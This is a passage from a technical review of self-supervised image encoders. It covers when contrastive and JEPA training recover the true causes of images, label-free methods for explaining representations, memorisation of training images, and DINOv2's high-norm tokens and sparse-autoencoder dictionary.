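Researchers also could not pick out the good runs without knowing the true causes, because reconstruction error and similar quantities did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings that had done best on one data set and one measure did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed, but in only 54.9% when the data set and the measure changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree about which representations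 are disentangled. These results all concern autoencoders that receive one picture at a time, whereas contrastive learning has more information to learn from.

### What pairs of pictures add

A contrastive learner also receives the information that two pictures belong together. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this can be enough to recover the causes up to a rotation, under these assumptions:

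- The causes lie on the surface of a sphere in $N$ dimensions, and every point on it is equally likely.
- The causes $\tilde c$ of the partner picture are usually close to $c$, with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa\, c \cdot \tilde c}$, where $\kappa$ sets how close.
- Different causes always produce different pictures.
- The encoder is flexible enough, its outputs also lie on a sphere, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of negatives.

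The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution that the encoder implies, which is proportional to $e^{m(c) \cdot m(\tilde c)/\tau}$.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Comparing the exponents gives $m(c) \cdot m(\tilde c) = \rho^2\, c \cdot \tilde c$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the output sphere. The encoder therefore preserves every angle between causes.
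3. A map that preserves angles is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. To see why, let $e_i$ be the unit vector along cause $i$, and set $u_i = m(e_i)/\rho$. The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. Step 2 gives $m(c) \cdot u_i = \rho\, c_i$, so $m(c) = \rho \sum_i c_i u_i$, which is linear in the causes.

The representation can therefore still be rotated by 45 degrees. Another of their theorems rules out such rotations for causes that fill a box instead of a sphere, provided that the loss uses a distance other than straight-line distance, such as city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences. By this measure, the point $(1, 0)$ is 1 away from the origin, but the rotated point $(0.71, 0.71)$ is 1.41 away. A rotated representation would therefore imply the wrong probabilities for partners, and its loss would be higher. The only remaining ambiguities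 are reordering, sign flips and rescaling. This result requires that the partners actually differ in the way the loss assumes.

The researchers tested this on 3DIdent by training encoders on pairs and scoring them in two ways. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the causes that a linear regression recovers from the whole representation. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each cause with a single coordinate and averages the correlations. All scores are percentages.

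| How partners differ | Space of the encoder's output | $R^2$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian change to the causes | Box | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace change to the causes | Box | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian change to the causes | Unbounded | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Gaussian change to the causes | Sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| SimCLR's image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5 | 46.3 |

A network trained directly on the true causes reached 98.7 and 99.3, so the best contrastive encoders came close to the ceiling. A linear regression on the raw pixels reached an $R^2$ of only about 5. For Gaussian changes in a box, the theory guarantees a linear match to the causes, but not one coordinate per cause. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, for similar results in simulations, that the shape of the box explains the closer match. The shape limits which linear maps are possible, since a square turned by 45 degrees, for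 example, no longer fits its original outline.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning finds the causes even when its assumptions are badly violated. In small simulations with a range of mismatched distributions, it recovered them with an $R^2$ above 98%, although the score dropped sharply when the causes were too tightly concentrated. The results are worse in the bottom two rows of the table, which are the closest to how people train image encoders. One row restricts the encoder's outputs to a sphere, as in SimCLR, even though the causes fill a box. The other also uses SimCLR's augmentations, and a linear readout then misses more than half of the variation in the causes. The good scores also depend on using the known causes to choose which images to pair, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs.

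Video is a more natural source of pairs. The researchers paired outlines of pedestrians from driving footage, taken about 0.05 seconds apart. A loss that assumed Laplace changes, where most causes stay nearly constant and a few change a lot, gave an MCC of 77.1, compared with 58.3 for a loss that assumed Gaussian changes. The theory helped because the right assumption about how scenes change made single coordinates easier to match with causes.

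### Augmentations decide which causes survive

With photographs, engineers usually make pairs by cropping and recolouring, which changes some causes and spares others. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the causes that are always the same in both views content, and those that may change style. They analysed a loss that rewards agreement between views and spread-out representations:

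$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2\right] - H(f(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the outputs are more spread out. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of negatives grows. Any trace of style in the output would make the two views disagree, and dropping any content would reduce the entropy, so the best encoder keeps all of the content and nothing else.

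Their proof allows the causes to depend on each other, which Zimmermann and colleagues' does not, but their guarantee is weaker. The output matches the content only up to an arbitrary invertible map, so it preserves the content as a whole, but a linear probe might not find a given cause in it.

They extended 3DIdent to seven kinds of object, with dependencies among the causes (the hares, for instance, tend to match their surroundings in colour). After training encoders with different augmentations, they measured how well each cause could be predicted from the result, with 1 as a perfect score:

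| Views made by | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Recolouring removed the hues and cropping removed the position, as the theory predicts. Neither augmentation changes the kind of object, so it should count as content in every row, but the encoder recovered it reliably only when the researchers combined the two. With crops alone, the encoder can match two views by their background colour. Colour distortion blocks that shortcut, which makes the object's shape useful for matching.

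Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the kind of object as the only content left in the combined case, but the object's position still scored 0.69 and the spotlight's position 0.93. This may be because the representation had more dimensions than the content needed. Another of their experiments suggests that training uses the spare dimensions for style, because doing so raises the entropy.

If a medical image encoder has no usable trace of tissue colour, that may be because an engineer chose colour distortion, not because colour is hard to learn. *SplitJEPA* (2026) makes a related point about newer methods, that a cause is invariant only relative to a way of pairing views and may change between views paired differently.

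A probe for style can apparently succeed by inferring style from correlated content, so successful probes also need careful interpretation. In a numerical test with independent causes, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict almost none of the style from the representation ($R^2$ of 0.07). When they made style depend on content, the figure rose to 0.80, even though in theory the representation should still exclude style. Content was predicted almost perfectly in both cases.

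### Training on labels instead

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that an ordinary classifier trained with labels can recover the causes up to a linear map. This does not guarantee that each coordinate matches a single cause, even though the labels name the classifier's outputs. The proof assumes that pictures of one category have causes clustered around a central point on a sphere, and that there are enough categories, spread widely enough.

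The linear freedom is easy to see in the formula. A classifier computes its scores as $Wf(x)$, where $W$ is the last layer's matrix of weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wf(x) = (WA^{-1})(Af(x)),$$

so another network could mix up all the coordinates of the representation, undo the mixing in the last layer and give exactly the same answers. The labels fix a direction for each category. They do not tie a coordinate to each cause.

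In simulations with five causes and 100 categories, a linear regression on networks trained with category labels recovered 99.8% of the variation in the causes. It recovered 82.1% with 20 causes, and 65.5% with five causes but very tight clusters. The researchers also trained networks on the same kind of data without labels, by treating every picture as its own category. Training with labels gave the higher score in all but one setting. This is about the closest the synthetic work comes to a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, and it slightly favours labels. However, it measures only how much a regression can recover, so it doesn't show whether people understand the result.

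Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category in simple images with known causes. On a set of coloured 3D shapes, a linear readout from the trained network correlated with object size at 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels. The network was not trained to report size, and the category did not depend on it. So a classifier does not always discard information that its labels don't depend on, even though it could.

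### Predicting representations and predicting words

Most of the recent theory concerns the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of one part or view of the data from that of another and never reconstructs pixels. The basic loss does not determine the coordinates of the representation. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ make no errors, then for any invertible matrix $A$ the encoder $Af$ makes none either, once the predictor becomes $A\,p(A^{-1}\,\cdot)$. Two separately trained models may therefore have learned the same thing in different coordinates. A description of coordinate 17 in one model would then not apply to the same coordinate in the other, though a linear map could align the two.

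LeJEPA, a 2025 version, adds a term that pushes the representations towards a round Gaussian cloud. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that this makes the causes linearly identifiable if and only if they are Gaussian. Training then recovers independent Gaussian causes up to a rotation, as in the 45-degree example. Many real causes have a different geometry. The direction from which a camera views an object is a point on a sphere, and the two joint angles of a robot arm form a torus, the surface of a ring. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that pushing the representations towards a distribution with the wrong geometry can distort how they represent such causes.

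*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) also derives linear recovery, but under the assumption that the model's prediction errors are Gaussian and as long as the predictor covers the whole space of causes. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each cause separately, up to relabelling and sign, and treats linear recovery as the most a JEPA achieves on its own.

Theorists have also studied next-token prediction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) models human-interpretable concepts as hidden variables that generate both a text and its next word, and analyses whether a model that learns to predict that word recovers the concepts in linear form. Such a theory is much harder to check against a working language model, because ordinary text has no list of true causes like the ten numbers behind a 3DIdent picture.

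### Decodable without a coordinate of its own

The two Gaussian encoders differed only in whether their output space was a box or unbounded. A linear probe could recover about 96% of the variation in the causes from either. Single coordinates matched single causes almost perfectly in the box encoder (98.3) but not in the unbounded one (54.9), a difference that linear probes alone would have missed.

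In the 45-degree example, the coordinate $c_1' = 0.71\,c_1 - 0.71\,c_2$ is highest for pictures that are dark and have the object far to the right. Someone who looked at the pictures with the highest values might call it a detector for dark scenes with something on the right, or conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings. The coordinate mixes the two causes because the representation is rotated. There is no superposition, since two causes fit into two dimensions.

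The position is still easy to recover as $c_1 = 0.71\,c_1' + 0.71\,c_2'$. A probe would find these weights, but only if trained on pictures with known positions. Steering the position alone also depends on those pictures. Raising $c_1'$ by 1 moves the object by 0.71 and darkens the scene by 0.71, whereas a change along the probe's direction moves only the object.

To find the right directions without labels, researchers need a further assumption, such as the assumption that changes are sparse, which helped with the pedestrian outlines. Sparse autoencoders similarly assume that few features are active at once. If that assumption is wrong for the data, an autoencoder can reconstruct every activation accurately and still learn features that don't correspond to the causes.

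### Where photographs break the assumptions

Nobody knows the true causes of a photograph or how many there are. One object can hide another, so different scenes can produce the same picture, but the proofs assume that this doesn't happen. Some causes, such as the kind of object, are discrete, while the theory of content and style assumes that causes are continuous.

Photographs also presumably cluster instead of filling the space of causes evenly. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, moderate unevenness did little harm, but recovery dropped sharply once the causes were more concentrated across the whole data set than within a typical pair, because a picture's partner was then no more similar to it than a random picture was.

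Augmentations imitate changes to the causes poorly. Rotating a picture changes both the object's position and its orientation, and distorting the colours of a 3DIdent picture produces combinations that its renderer cannot make. The proofs also describe the best possible solution, while training uses a finite number of pictures and negatives and stops at a good one.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested their idea on real photographs, using attributes that human annotators assigned. Linear decoders applied to two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could predict most of the attributes better than chance. Decoders could also predict some attributes, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, from the raw pixels or from an untrained network. The attributes are probably not the true causes, so these results support linear decodability in photographs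 but don't confirm the theorem.

Zimmermann and colleagues' proof about contrastive learning applies to the output that enters the loss. In SimCLR, that is the output of the projection head, so the proof does not cover the earlier layer that researchers keep and later try to interpret.

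## Explaining SimCLR and other image encoders that have no output label

A common way to explain a classifier's answer is a heatmap. A program takes one output number, such as the score for "dog", and divides the credit for it among the pixels, for instance by blanking out parts of the picture and recording how far the score falls. SimCLR with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, instead turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and contrastive training doesn't tie any of them to a label. A heatmap for one of these numbers would therefore explain a quantity that nobody can describe.

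Encoders related to SimCLR have the same problem. BYOL uses self-distillation, as DINO does. VICReg pulls the outputs for two views of an image together while keeping each coordinate varied and uncorrelated with the others. Barlow Twins makes each coordinate agree across views and discourages correlations between coordinates.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that trying to give each coordinate its own cause did not make the heatmaps easier to read. They trained variational autoencoders with penalties meant to separate the causes, then drew a heatmap for each coordinate. Several coordinates often highlighted the same part of a picture, and one switched from the inside of a square to its edges between two similar pictures. A stronger penalty slightly reduced the overlap for handwritten digits but increased it for simple shapes.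 The increase is not very surprising, since a shape's position and size both show at its edges.

### Heatmaps from a similarity score

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead explain the whole vector at once. They hold the picture's own representation $f(x)$ fixed and score any altered version $\tilde x$ by its inner product with it:

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle, \qquad b_i = a_i(g_x, x).$$

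Here $a_i$ is the importance that an existing heatmap method gives to pixel $i$ when explaining the single number $g_x$. Coordinates with large values in $f(x)$ get the most weight. With many heatmap methods, the importances add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ minus a constant that depends on the method's baseline, such as a blank picture.

Suppose an encoder represents a photograph as the sum of two-coordinate vectors, one for each part of the picture. A dog's head contributes $(2,0)$, the grass $(1,3)$ and the sky $(0,1)$, so the representation is $(3,4)$ and its inner product with itself is 25. Blanking the head leaves $(1,4)$, whose inner product with $(3,4)$ is 19, so the head gets an importance of 6. The grass gets 15 and the sky 4. The grass matters most to this vector, but we can't tell from these scores why the picture lies near or far from pictures of dogs.

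Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that a representation can move away from its original position in many directions, some of which mean nothing to a person. In their method, COCOA, the user chooses a reference set $R$ and a comparison set $F$, and the method explains

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s(x, r) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u \in F} s(x, u),$$

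where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two representations. If the reference pictures are dogs whose representations point along $(1,0)$, and the comparison pictures point along $(0,1)$, the photograph scores $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. Blanking the head lowers this to −0.73, while blanking the grass raises it to 0.45. The two methods therefore rank the same parts very differently:

| Part of the picture | Fall in inner product when blanked | Fall in COCOA's score when blanked |
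|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 0.53 |
| Grass | 15 | −0.65 |
| Sky | 4 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of heatmap pass basic checks. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that masking the highest-ranked pixels moved the representation much further than masking random ones. Lin and colleagues started from a blurred picture and restored pixels in order of importance, while a separate linear classifier estimated the probability of the reference set's category. For SimCLR on ImageNet, using a common heatmap method, Integrated Gradients, the average probability was 0.42 with COCOA and 0.36 with similarity to the picture itself. For SimSiam, an encoder trained without negatives, COCOA did slightly worse when pixels were restored (0.39 against 0.40) and slightly better when they were removed.

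These heatmaps show which pixels matter, but not which property of those pixels matters. If the dog's head is highlighted, the representation may depend on its outline, fur or colour. COCOA also explains only the comparison the user sets up, so it is unlikely to reveal a property nobody thought to ask about.

Heatmaps can still help compare training objectives. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained separate networks on handwritten digits to reconstruct the image, remove noise, fill in missing parts or name the digit. Heatmaps from different objectives correlated at 0.31 to 0.44, and the network trained on labels was no more of an outlier than the others. By this measure, switching between unlabelled tasks changed which parts of the image the network used about as much as switching to labels did.

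### Predicting clusters from human concepts

An ordinary probe predicts a human concept from an image's representation. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did the reverse. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters by the distance between their representations, labelled each photograph with many concepts, and trained a linear model to predict its cluster from those concepts. The concepts included objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style. Most of the labels came from classifiers trained on other data sets, but those for the 1,000 ImageNet categories came from people.

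Their measure is the mutual information between a photograph's cluster $q$ and its concepts $y$,

$$I(q; y) = H(q) - H(q \mid y).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the uncertainty about the cluster before the concepts are known, and $H(q \mid y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally large clusters of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, $H(q) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the concepts include both colour and shape, no uncertainty remains, so the information is 1.39. If they include only shape, an uncertainty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ remains, so the information is 0.69. The researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty from the linear model's error on new photographs, which tends to overstate it.

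The example also shows an advantage over ordinary probes. If the two red clusters lie at opposite corners of a square and the two blue clusters at the other two, no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour would do no better than chance, even though every cluster has an obvious description.

Laina and colleagues compared several dozen self-supervised encoders with networks of the same architecture trained on labels. A selection appears below, with the information normalised to a maximum of 100. MoCo-v3 is another contrastive method, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

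| Architecture | Training | Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | – | 83.2 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins | 73.5 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | – | 94.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 |

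Networks trained on labels score well above the others, partly because the test's list of concepts includes the categories they were trained on.

Among the self-supervised ResNets, those with higher accuracy mostly scored higher on interpretability too. However, accuracy was measured on the same ImageNet categories, so the two measures overlap. Adding scenes to a list of concepts that already contained these categories raised the score of MoCo-v1, an early and weaker version, by 2.9 points, but that of MoCo-v3 by only 0.3. MoCo-v3's clusters matched ImageNet's categories more closely and other concepts less. Accuracy also doesn't fully determine the interpretability ranking. SeLa-v2, which clusters images during training, had lower accuracy (71.8%) than DINO's ResNet but a higher interpretability score (70.0).

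Reverse probing can find only groupings that the concept list describes. Two clusters looked like "French horn" until the researchers added concepts such as "person", which separated pictures of the instrument from pictures of people with it. A low score may therefore mean that the list is incomplete. The method also treats all photographs in a cluster as the same, and its scores depend on the number of clusters. Unlike the tests of individual features, the score did not use human judgments of the clusters.

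### Drawing what a representation keeps

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, needed no list of concepts. They trained a diffusion model to remove noise from photographs while it also received each photograph's representation $h = f(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h)\rVert^2\right].$$

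The encoder stays frozen. After training, the researchers fix one $h$ and generate several pictures from different random noise. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which later used the method on another encoder, states that the representation contains whatever the pictures share and leaves out whatever varies between them.

Bordes and colleagues compared the backbone's output, the 2,048 numbers that people normally use, with the projection head's output in SimCLR, VICReg, DINO and Barlow Twins. Pictures generated from the backbone's output closely resembled the original, down to the animal's pose and size. With DINO and SimCLR, these pictures also reflected changes the researchers made to the original's scale and background colours, and its conversion to greyscale, but not a vertical shift. Pictures generated from the projection head's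 output varied much more. The head seemed to keep the object's scale but lose the background colour and whether the picture was in colour or greyscale.

The augmentations seem to have removed information mostly from the projection head's output, while the backbone kept much of what they were supposed to remove. Linear probes on the backbone were also about 10 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than those on the head.

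Pictures generated from the encodings of a network trained on labels varied more, especially in the background and the object's style. Some of this variety may come from the generator, which matched that network's encodings less closely. Bordes and colleagues ran the generated pictures back through each encoder and ranked photographs by how close their encodings were to those of the generated pictures. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for the network trained on labels.

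The generator can also show the effect of editing a representation. The researchers took a photograph of a dog in clothes, found the coordinates most often active among its nearest neighbours in SimCLR's representation, and set them to zero. The generator then drew clothes without a dog. When they instead gave those coordinates the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, it drew that dog in various clothes. So the dog and the clothes were encoded at least partly in different coordinates, even though SimCLR was trained without labels.

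A property shared by all the generated pictures may not be recorded in $h$, because the generator fills in missing details with whatever is usual in its training data. If $h$ contained only "polar bear", every picture would probably show a white animal, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that $h$ also recorded colour separately. A property that varies between pictures may still be in $h$, because the generator may have failed to use it. The method also doesn't show which of the vector's contents a later classifier uses.

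### Explaining a representation by its training images

Another way to explain a representation is to name the training images behind it. Some methods for classifiers estimate how removing a training image would change the loss on a new one. Crabbé and van der Schaar could find no obvious version for contrastive losses, which depend on pairs of images. KREPES, the method that Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, gets round this by approximating the encoder with a simpler model. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The method has four steps:

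1. Compute a similarity $k(x, x')$ between images from the frozen encoder's gradients. It is high if a small change to the weights would affect the outputs for both images in similar ways. This similarity is called the empirical neural tangent kernel.
2. Choose a limited set of training images as landmarks and write the representation as a weighted sum, $f(x) = \sum_l k(x_l, x)\,A_l + \gamma$, where $A_l$ is a vector of coefficients for landmark $x_l$ and $\gamma$ is a constant shift.
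3. Start from coefficients $A_0$ that depend only on the similarities, and take one calculated step that reduces a self-supervised loss, such as SimCLR's. Record the change $\Delta A_l$ for each landmark.
4. Score the influence of landmark $x_l$ on a new image $x_t$ as $k(x_l, x_t)\,\lVert \Delta A_l\rVert$.

The most similar training image need not be the most influential. A landmark with similarity 0.9 and a change of 0.05 has an influence of 0.045, while one with similarity 0.5 and a change of 0.2 has an influence of 0.10. Scores can also be negative. In one example, a bird had a negative score for a similar-looking image of a dark aeroplane against the sky, which Zarvandi and colleagues interpret as the loss pushing the two apart.

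One test of KREPES measured how often the most influential landmark had the same label as the new example, though KREPES had not used the labels. On Adult, a data set about people and their incomes, the labels matched in 87.2% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the nearest neighbour in the encoder's representation. On Covertype, a data set about forests, they matched in 77.2% of cases, compared with 55.0% for the nearest neighbour. The simpler model's classification accuracy was also within about 1.1 percentage points of the original network's on five data sets, and the two models' predicted probabilities had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.88.

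In a deletion test, the researchers removed the ten most influential landmarks from a classifier that uses the 50 nearest neighbours in the original encoder's representation. Its confidence fell by 0.045 to 0.081, whereas removing ten random landmarks lowered it by at most 0.0012. This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests because influential landmarks are similar to the test image by construction, so many are probably among its neighbours, while random ones rarely are. Removing the ten nearest neighbours instead of ten random landmarks would have been a harder comparison.

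KREPES also found that, on Adult, the representation preserved gender and family relationship more strongly than education or occupation. On FairFace, a set of labelled face photographs, the top landmark for Southeast Asian faces was an East Asian face 33% of the time. For Indian faces, it was another Indian face only 30% of the time. These patterns are reasons to check a system built on the encoder, but they don't show that it would treat these groups unfairly.

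A close match in predictions doesn't guarantee that the simpler model gives the right reasons for them. KREPES doesn't retrain the encoder without an influential image, so its scores don't directly measure that image's effect. Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, add that for large networks the ranking depends on four approximations: random combinations of the network's outputs, compressed gradients, a sample of landmarks and the fitted coefficients. A small error in the similarities can change which landmarks rank highest. In a small synthetic example, the uncertainty from refitting the coefficients was 28 times the gap between the top five landmarks and the rest. Computing the similarities more precisely could not have certified that top five, although the ranking might still have been stable.

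### Memorised training images

An encoder can also memorise details of a single training image. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested for this using crops that showed only background, such as a patch of water. A good encoder's output for that crop might indicate a water bird, because water and water birds often occur together. If the output indicates a black swan, and the original photograph contained one, the encoder may have memorised the link between that patch of water and the swan.

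To separate memorisation from ordinary correlation, the researchers trained two encoders on different parts of ImageNet, $A$ and $B$, and held out a third part. They gave both encoders a background crop from an image in $A$ and looked up its nearest neighbours among the held-out images. They counted the image as memorised if the neighbours showed the right object for the encoder trained on $A$ but not for the one trained on $B$.

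With VICReg, more than 15% of images met this test after 1,000 passes through the training data. In the reverse case, only the encoder that had never seen the image gave the right object. This stayed below 5% and gives an estimate of how often such results occur by chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. For the 1% of images with the most confident predictions, the predicted object was right nearly 95% of the time. Some neighbours matched the species of badger in the original photograph, European or American, although ImageNet has a single label for both.

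The amount of memorisation depended heavily on the training objective. Meehan and colleagues measured it by how much more accurate the encoder trained on the images was than the one that wasn't, using the most confident 20% of predictions from each. The gap was about 8 percentage points for BYOL, 9 for a network trained on labels, 10 for SimCLR and over 30 for VICReg and Barlow Twins. Larger networks memorised more. But SimCLR and Barlow Twins had similar probe accuracy on ImageNet, so capability alone does not explain strong memorisation. Changing one setting in VICReg's loss also greatly reduced its memorisation with little effect on probe accuracy.

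Standard evaluations can miss the problem. As VICReg's training went from 250 to 1,000 passes, the gap grew from under 10 points to over 30, while the difference between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images hardly changed. A researcher who interprets an encoder using its own training images could therefore mistake a remembered pairing for a general concept, and should repeat the analysis on new images. (Diffusion models can memorise training images too, but there the evidence comes from the pictures they generate.)

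Most of these measurements used the projection head's output. Training pushes that output to be the same for different crops of one image, which may be why the output for a patch of water can reveal the swan. Meehan and colleagues found considerably less memorisation in the backbone, but they could still reconstruct some training images from it. Their main test covers only the object's category and requires a second encoder trained on comparable data, so it cannot measure everything an encoder has memorised. It also doesn't show where the network stores what it memorised, and the researchers could not explain why some training objectives lead to much more memorisation than others.

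## DINOv2 and its dictionary of 32,000 concepts

DINO, the self-distillation method from 2021, appeared to let people look directly inside an encoder that has no output labels. They looked at its attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information. For each token, an attention head computes positive weights $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$ over all the tokens, which add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector calculated from token $i$. Researchers can draw the summary token's weights on the patches as a map of the photograph. In DINO's last layer, these maps often outline the main object, though the training used no outlines or labels.

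Caron and colleagues checked the maps against PASCAL VOC12, a set of photographs in which people have traced the objects. They made a mask from the patches that held 60% of the attention and computed its Jaccard overlap with the object, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a mask of 50 patches and an object of 40 share 30 patches, the overlap is 30/60, or 50%. DINO's small transformer reached 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same architecture trained on labels and 22.0% for a random baseline.

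*Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps at every layer and found that networks trained on labels had much worse maps than self-supervised ones in the late layers, but more comparable maps in the early and middle layers. The contrastive method MoCo and two networks that learn by filling in masked patches gave overlaps comparable to DINO's, so the outlines don't seem to depend on DINO's training method. Like a heatmap, an attention map shows where the information comes from, but not which properties the network represents.

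### High-norm tokens and registers

DINOv2, DINO's 2023 successor, combines DINO's loss for whole images with a second loss for masked patches. It was a much stronger encoder, but its attention maps had bright specks in empty parts of the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the specks to a few patch tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most were below 100.

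These high-norm tokens sat on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as plain sky. To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens:

| Token | Own position (accuracy, %) | Own pixels (error) | ImageNet category (%) | Aircraft type (%) | Car model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 18.38 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
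| High-norm patch | 22.8 | 25.23 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Summary token | – | – | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

A high-norm token on a patch of sky had lost much of the information about that patch, but a probe could often use it to identify the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

To give the network other places to store it, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, but they used four. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel with a category, rose from 46.6 to 47.9. LOST, a program that finds objects using an encoder's patch features, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one test with DINOv2. It did slightly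 worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

The high-norm tokens are weak evidence that stronger models are harder to read. They appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and only after a third of the training, which fits the claim. But a network trained on labels had them too, at a size where DINOv2 did not. And if DINOv2's accuracy had depended on its being hard to read, removing the specks should have lowered its scores, but it did not.

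Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced them to particular neurons. Editing those neurons' activations in a trained network removes the high-norm tokens from the patches and imitates the effect of registers. This explains how the network makes the tokens, but not why it learns to make them.

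### A dictionary that survives retraining

Clean attention maps don't show what the patch vectors contain. To find out, Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a mid-sized DINOv2 with registers. The model turns a picture into 261 tokens (256 patches, four registers and the summary token), each a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 32,000 entries, about 42 per dimension, and represents each token with 8 of them. These representations explain over 88% of the variance in the activations.

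An ordinary sparse autoencoder would have been a poor basis for such a catalogue, because a second training run can produce a different catalogue. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) measured this by matching the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. Ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 scored 0.54, even though only their random initialization differed.

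Their solution was to keep the entries close to real activations. The program first groups the activations and takes the average of each group, giving a fixed set of points $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. Each dictionary entry $d_i$ must then be a weighted average of these points:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

If the fixed points are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, an entry could be $(1,1)$ or $(1.5, 0.5)$, but not $(3,-1)$. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. A version that allows small departures from the hull reached an agreement of 0.93 between runs. It explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary autoencoder. For the large DINOv2 dictionary, the fixed points were 128,000 group averages from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures.

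Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the entries are the model's own features. Part of the improvement may come from the constraint concentrating the entries in fewer directions, which makes close matches easier to find.

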